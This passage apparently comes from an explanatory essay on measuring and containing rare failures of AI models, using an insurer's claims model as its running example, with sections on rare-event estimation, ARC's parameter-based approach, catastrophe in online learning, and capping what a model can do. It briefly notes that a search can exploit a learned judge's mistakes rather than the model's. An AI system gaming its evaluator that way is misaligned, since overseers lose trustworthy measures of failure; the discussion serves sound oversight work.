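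These methods need a way to tell when a run is getting closer to failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the ideal guide would be the probability that an unfinished reply will end in failure. But before the first word, that probability is the number the researchers are trying to find, so they have to use an approximate guide, which may miss a failure that comes without warning.

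A program also has to be able to recognise the failure. That is easy if the failure is naming a particular chemical, but not if it is a decision that an assessor would reject only after an afternoon's work. At $20 a verdict, assessing even 9,000 runs would cost $180,000. A learned judge would be cheaper, but the search might then find the judge's mistakes instead of the model's, as the Road Runner program did.

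Researchers at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, hope to calculate the probability of a failure from the model's parameters, without any sampling. Similarly, we can calculate that six dice will all show a six once in 46,656 throws on average, without throwing them. That calculation assumes the dice are independent. If they are glued together so that they always match, the true probability is one in six. Training can create similar dependencies inside a network, and ARC wants to find them by monitoring training.

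ARC has a method that estimates the average output of one simple kind of network with random parameters more efficiently than sampling does. ARC does not yet have a good way to describe the structure that training creates. It has also done little work on realistic inputs, or on defining mathematically what the model should avoid. For now, this is a research plan that the insurer can't use.

### Which uses can tolerate isolated errors

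Most work doesn't need this much reliability. If an insurer's model wrongly pays one $500 claim in 100,000, the mistakes cost an average of half a cent per claim, far less than looking for them would. A garbled sentence in a translated menu does even less harm. Isolated errors are acceptable in these uses because each loss is small and someone can usually put it right.

A customer whose valid claim the model refuses will probably complain, and the assessor can then correct the decision, but a customer who is paid too much may say nothing. The insurer should therefore direct more of its audits at payments.

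The errors also have to be isolated, because even an error rate of one in 100,000 offers little protection if all the errors occur on one day. If the model misreads the policy on leaks from a neighbour's flat, it will refuse every such claim after a storm. If hundreds of firms use the same trading model, they may all make the same bad trade in the same minute.

Other uses can't tolerate even one error of the wrong kind. Saunders and colleagues point out that a car may drive too slowly while it learns, but must never hit a pedestrian. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which includes serious medical errors and discriminatory prison sentences. For these uses, the relevant measure is the total risk over the system's lifetime. With a failure rate of one in 100,000, a system that makes a million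 decisions will almost certainly fail at least once. For a 99% chance of no failure, the rate would have to be about one in 100 million, and confirming that rate would take 300 million clean audits.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. They also show that a learner can avoid both outcomes under the two assumptions from the section on deferral, about similar situations and a simple enough mentor, and that even its total extra risk then approaches zero.

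Cohen and colleagues add that an event's rarity under human control is a reason for caution. People live with one-in-ten risks, but they work hard to keep devastating events very unlikely. A rise from 1% to 2% should therefore worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. An insurer can't measure a one-in-a-billion risk with audits, but it may be able to remove the risk by limiting what the model can do. If the payment system blocks any transfer above $10,000 without the assessor's signature, no single mistake can cost more than that. The model could still make thousands of smaller wrong payments, but random audits can find those.
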